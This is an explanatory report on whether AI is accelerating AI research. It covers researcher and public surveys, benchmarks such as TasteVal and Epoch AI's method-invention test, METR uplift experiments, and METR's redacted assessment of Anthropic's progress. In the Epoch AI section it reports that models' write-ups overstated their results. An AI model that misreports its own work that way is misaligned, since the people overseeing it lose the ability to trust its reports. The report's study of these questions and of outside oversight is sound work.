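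It is easier to accept that something could happen than to predict that it will, and researchers' forecasts were more cautious. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent put the chance of dramatically faster technological progress at 20% within two years of that point and 80% within 30 years. For AI vastly better than humans at every profession, the medians were 10% and 60% over the same periods. So the typical researcher in 2023 expected a dramatic acceleration eventually but thought a sudden one unlikely.

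These estimates aren't very firm. When Grace and colleagues asked how many years it would take for such machines to have a 50% chance of existing, the combined answer was 17. When they asked how likely the machines were to exist by certain dates, the answers implied 34 years.

In a pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters whether AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024 (METR, 2025). The median expert put the chance of this threefold acceleration at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 8%. When asked to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the two groups nearly agreed, with medians of 20.5% and 18%.

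The experts and superforecasters disagreed about the consequences. The survey asked how likely four extreme events were, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a single year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. With 18 participants, the exact numbers mean little, but people who roughly agree on how fast AI will advance can evidently still disagree widely about its effects.

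The institute also runs a larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticizes the question for making people choose between three scenarios. The rapid scenario also included prize-winning novels and new cures for cancer, so the answers are a poor measure of how many experts expect faster research.

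Experts on the panel have also underestimated AI. In late 2025, their median forecast was that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, about five years early, though this meant solving only 5 of the 15 problems.

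### The one thing that worries them most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked a much more open question. In June and July 2024, they surveyed 4,260 researchers who had posted AI papers online, asking, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, and 1.6% named speed. The sample answer about speed described how quickly companies are putting AI into everything, not AI building AI. Another 1% worried that progress would slow down.

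O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. They also criticize the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they could predict the future. But a question that allows only one worry can't show how many people have a second. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 5%, the median in 2023, may still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. People are especially unlikely to name acceleration if they see it mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, as 18 of Field and colleagues' participants did.

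### Where researchers and the public differ

Researchers are far more optimistic about AI than the public. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Job loss greatly concerned 25% of experts and 56% of the public. However, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, so most experts expect what Ron Theusch mainly fears.

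Researchers and the public also differ on how fast AI should progress. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the researchers, 35% chose slower progress and 39% chose faster progress. In the AI Policy Institute's poll that year, a large majority of Americans preferred slowing down. The questions were worded differently and the researchers came from many countries, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

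Researchers and the public are much closer in their views of specific harms. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey of the British public and found the same top three harms in both: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Opinion is more divided on rogue machines. Eileen Yam of Pew told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that a notable share of Americans mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* when describing AI's risks in their own words. One researcher in O'Donovan and colleagues' study named the computers from the same two films and said the worry was what people would do with much stupider AI, not those computers.

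In McClain and colleagues' surveys, 56% of experts and about six in ten adults worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Slightly more than half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

None of these comparisons includes a direct question about AI speeding up its own development. LEAP came closest in late 2025, with a round of questions designed around that possibility. But the questions it reports for both experts and the public were about proxies such as data centers and very small companies worth $10 billion. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later round of questions for both groups about AI's long-term abilities and effect on society, which are also proxies.

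The public may find a sudden leap to superhuman AI more plausible than AI researchers did. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, about a third of Americans thought it very likely that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. In a separate 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance to a similar jump within two years. The comparison is rough because AI progressed rapidly between the surveys and their definitions of the starting point differed.

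### Who answers and who signs

Most of the researchers invited to these surveys didn't reply.

| Study | When people answered | Researchers who took part | Response rate | Closest question to acceleration worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Whether the argument for an intelligence explosion is correct |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% | The one thing that worries them most |
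| Field | Not stated | 111 | About 10% | Whether catastrophic risks are overstated |
| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 25 | 14% | How automated AI research compares with other AI risks |

A low response rate distorts survey results most when people's opinions affect whether they reply. To guard against this, Grace and colleagues paid participants $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Only 8% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, so enthusiasts and alarmists can't have dominated the results. But people working in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, and 77% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked at universities or research organizations. The large surveys therefore provide little evidence about the views of the people who are automating AI research.

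Those people also have the most at stake. An employee of an AI company may gain if investors believe its models will soon improve themselves, but may lose if that belief leads to strict regulation. AI safety researchers' funding depends on others taking the risks seriously. Funders of AI safety work paid for the 2023 survey, and an AI safety training program paid for the 25 interviews. As with the public polls, the questions about self-improving AI come mostly from people who already worry about it.

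Signed statements include some people whom surveys miss. In July 2026, 1,171 AI company employees called for tools to pace automated research, far more than the seven whom Field and colleagues interviewed. Their statement is also more recent than any survey in the table. Publicly criticizing the direction of one's own industry takes more conviction than answering a survey, so the signatures are good evidence that many insiders take the risk seriously.

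Signed statements can't show what share of AI insiders are worried. Someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their job or never seen the text. People can also sign the same short statement while believing quite different things. In 2023, many leading researchers signed a sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People who put that risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign sincerely, without thinking that AI would speed up its own development. An anonymous survey of everyone at the signers' companies would show how common their worry is there.

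## Measurements of AI doing AI research

Surveys record what insiders think about AI research automation, but researchers have also begun to measure it. Some compare AI's work with people's in controlled tests, and others study company records of what AI agents do. AI now beats experts at some research tasks that have a clear score, but it still does poorly at inventing new methods. The best evidence that AI is speeding up a whole company's progress comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check most of it.

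### Choosing the next experiment

Good researchers waste few experiments, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill in AI models separately from coding. The model being tested only described experiments in words. A second AI agent, the same one every time, wrote the code, ran it on a single powerful chip and reported the results. The model had up to 40 hours of chip time to get the best score it could on each of eight tasks.

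Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar one. The AI being tested must select 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, which is in nine languages and full of spam and cookie notices. The score depends on how well a small model predicts clean text after training on the selection.

They also paid 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, without using AI to design experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and only the best human attempt counted. If that expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model was twice as efficient. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

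The efficiency of leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores, relative to the experts', doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends come from the same runs, and they probably differ because scores rise slowly toward the end of a run. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score in 20 hours and spends another 20 on the last 5%. A model that does slightly more than 5% better at every stage would match the expert's final score in half the time, so a small improvement in quality can make a model look much faster.

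Which trend matters more depends on what limits research. A company short of chips benefits a lot if AI gets the same results from half the compute. If progress depends on results that no expert has reached, the slower trend matters more.

The tasks also suit AI because each has a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. The drop could be due to chance, given how few tasks there were, and the experts, unlike the model, had been able to see their scores. Models were also worse than people at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest human attempts began by checking how much the score varied from run to run, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. However, an Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282 on average and an expert's cost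 $9,123, so a model with an expert's budget might do better still.

### Inventing a new method

In a harder test, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. It was too new for the models in the main test to know about.

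Owen (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that cost thousands of dollars. If the human method had raised a test score from 40 to 60, these models would have reached 43 and 40.4. Two newer models, which already had information about the method, did better but didn't fully solve the task. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. If people have to check every claim, they lose some of the time that AI saves them, so AI speeds up research less.

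In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished conference submissions, so the agents couldn't have memorized the answers or found them online. The agents did all the engineering and wrote papers. The researchers behind the original submissions reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and someone who has spent months on a question may judge other work on it harshly. But Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and the agents' logs, so readers can judge whether the rejections were fair.

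Models also have trouble judging which ideas are worth pursuing. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and had experienced researchers choose the better one in each pair. Claude Fable 5 agreed with their choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% by chance. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the research that people in four fields went on to do. Models were fairly good at finding the general directions but much worse at turning them into the concrete approaches that people pursued. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap.

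Both tests measure agreement with people, so a brilliant idea that no human researcher would have liked counts as a failure. Epoch AI's test doesn't have this problem, because any method that worked equally well would have passed.

### Why these results don't conflict

The results of *TasteVal* and Epoch AI's test can both be right because the tests measure different skills. In *TasteVal*, a model is given the problem and the scoring method, and it can do well by combining existing techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature. None contained a genuinely new component, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. Matching the method in Epoch AI's test probably requires a new component. A model could therefore be excellent at choosing experiments that use known techniques but poor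 at inventing new ones.

The human experts in *TasteVal* didn't invent new methods either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known techniques, 20% adjusted a standard recipe and 8% modified an existing component. Perhaps hardly anyone invents a new method in 40 hours of chip time when there is a safer way to get a good score. Epoch AI also compared the models it tested with a human success good enough to publish. Most researchers with the same few thousand dollars might have fallen far short of it too, so the gap between AI and a typical researcher may be smaller than the 15% figure suggests.

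*TasteVal* is evidence that AI can already speed up progress if most of it comes from many modest improvements. If progress depends on rare inventions instead, people will continue to set the pace until AI does much better on tests like Epoch AI's.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling into two existing models of AI progress. One is the AI Futures Model, from the group behind *AI 2027*. With its usual settings, better research judgment alone makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the last in 51% of simulations. With the *TasteVal* trend, that share rises to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The results rest on the assumption that AI improves as quickly at choosing problems as at choosing experiments, which *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* give some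 reason to doubt.

In the other model, Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that AI's help to researchers was still too small for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Better-chosen experiments would add to that help by getting more out of the same chips. If AI did all of a lab's research, the combined help would be enough to sustain acceleration under most of the model's assumptions. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would be enough only under the more favorable half of those assumptions, and under none of them if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

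### Experiments with people

These tests didn't measure how much faster people work with AI, which requires comparing work done with and without it. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

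METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools. Programmers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI probably sped people up by late 2025, perhaps by much more than these estimates.

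The people and tasks that benefit most from AI tend to drop out of the experiment, leaving those AI helps least. A programmer who expects AI to cut a day's work to an hour won't want to risk having to do it without AI. As the tools improve, it gets harder to find anyone willing to work without them.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours to speed up a script for training a model. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

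Random assignment makes this good evidence that the newer model was more helpful on this task. But nobody worked without AI, so the result doesn't show how much AI helped in total. The task also had a clear measure of success, the script's running time, which makes it the kind of work that AI already does well.

### From faster tasks to faster progress

Even a large speed-up on individual tasks can have a modest effect on a whole project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 for writing code and 50 for waiting for training runs, making sense of results and deciding what to do next. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes 5 days. The other work still takes 50, so the project takes 55 days, which is about 1.8 times as fast as before.

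If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The table shows how much faster the whole project gets.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | AI makes it 10 times faster | AI makes it 100 times faster | AI makes it instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |

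When AI handles half the work, making the AI another ten times faster adds very little to the overall speed, while extending its help to 80% of the work doubles it. The tasks AI can't yet do are therefore a better guide to future acceleration than how fast it does the others. Progress could stay modest for years while AI gets faster at coding, then speed up sharply when AI takes over most of the remaining work.

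The formula assumes that people keep doing the same projects in the same way. In practice, they do more of whatever has become easier. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had still more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, though an agent may write three lines where a person would have written one. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

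In a survey of people who use AI at work, METR (2026) distinguished between how much faster they do things and how much more valuable their work becomes. Measured by speed, someone who makes a chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day has saved nearly a day. But if nobody would have spent a day on that chart, the real gain is much smaller.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours. The figure for March was 23%. According to Udinmwen, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but did far worse at complex coding.

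The rise to 46% probably reflects a real improvement, but the agents didn't get the same tasks each month, because researchers choose what to give them. If researchers learned which tasks suit an agent, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. The success rate would understate the agents' progress if researchers gave them more ambitious tasks. In its September report, OpenAI used AI to judge whether similar tasks had succeeded and left out those with no clear outcome, which may be the tasks most like open-ended research.

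That report also shows that agents often need help on longer work. Over half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and $2,400 by October. These figures measure inputs to research, and spending more on agents may not increase what a company learns by the same proportion. OpenAI also found that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but noted that its supply of compute had grown too, so agents may not account for the whole increase. It expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures.

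In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. But on November 29, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

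These seemingly contradictory statements may use different comparisons. The October finding compares progress with the company's past trend, while Kavukcuoglu may have been comparing it with what the company would have achieved without AI. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be helping a great deal even though progress continues at its old pace. A company can also release more often without progressing faster if each release is a smaller improvement. The October figures are probably better evidence, since an executive talking to the press has products to promote.

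### An outside assessment of Anthropic

METR assessed how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which is closer to what people worry about than the number of tasks the company's agents complete. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

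Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic had improved unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make its later pace look faster by comparison. Another is that the change in pace really does vary between companies, as Google DeepMind's steady trend suggests.

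Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public couldn't have seen the acceleration clearly from released models alone, because someone could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then returned to its old pace. METR also had scores for unreleased models, which make a lasting acceleration look more likely.

METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore have made its progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

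That guess has no comparison group, because no otherwise identical company had the same staff and chips but worked without AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. METR mostly measured AI helping people, which is well short of AI improving itself without them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

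In informal polls on the company's internal chat, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, a much larger speed-up than METR measured. This could fit with progress that is only twice as fast. Under the formula for partial automation, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the overall speed would about double.

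Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar figure with a different method. Models improve through more compute and better software, and AI assistance mainly speeds up software. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and compute matter equally, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times as much effective labor. After allowing for uncertainty at each step and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes roughly ten times as much effective labor.

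This agreement with the staff's estimate is interesting but weak evidence. Employees voted with emoji, METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought they were faster when they were slower. The two explanations also lead to very different expectations if AI's help to staff rises from 12-fold to 120-fold. With partial automation, overall progress would go from 2 times to about 2.2 times the old pace. In Cotra's simple model, software progress would speed up by roughly another factor of three. Watching what happens as Anthropic's agents improve might show which explanation is right, but better estimates of the company's current pace wouldn't.

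### What outsiders can't check

Companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down how much AI speeds up their research. A lab that says its AI is building better AI may attract investors and staff, but it may also attract regulators or trigger its own safety rules. Anthropic's rules set a threshold for when AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

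Anthropic's public and private statements about the speed-up differed. According to Brinsa, its public report in August described a significant speed-up, but less than a doubling. The private version of the same report put the central estimate just below a doubling and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement wasn't necessarily wrong, but it would have left readers more certain than the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

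In May, METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier report, finding that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that its February models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR could reach judgments like these because it saw material that the public didn't.

Outsiders have to trust METR on the most important points of the November assessment because Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help competitors. People who worry about acceleration have reason to take that concern seriously, since publishing the evidence might speed up AI development further. An inspector who reported to a government could see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

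METR also has possible conflicts of interest. It took no payment from Anthropic, but one team member discussed a role with the company, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, so nobody outside the company knows whether safety research is getting its share of any speed-up.

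News coverage leaves out much of this uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The figure comes mainly from scores on well-specified tasks, but someone who read only that summary could reasonably assume that METR had measured the speed of all the company's research.

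Those scores are also becoming less informative, because Anthropic's models already do so well on many of its tests that they have little room left to improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

A company could produce better evidence by running METR's pilot on its own projects. It could give randomly chosen teams last year's models for a month, then compare their useful progress with that of teams using the latest models. The company would lose some research time, and a month may be too short for projects that depend on long training runs. But it would have a comparison group, and it could publish the difference in progress without revealing what any team had discovered.
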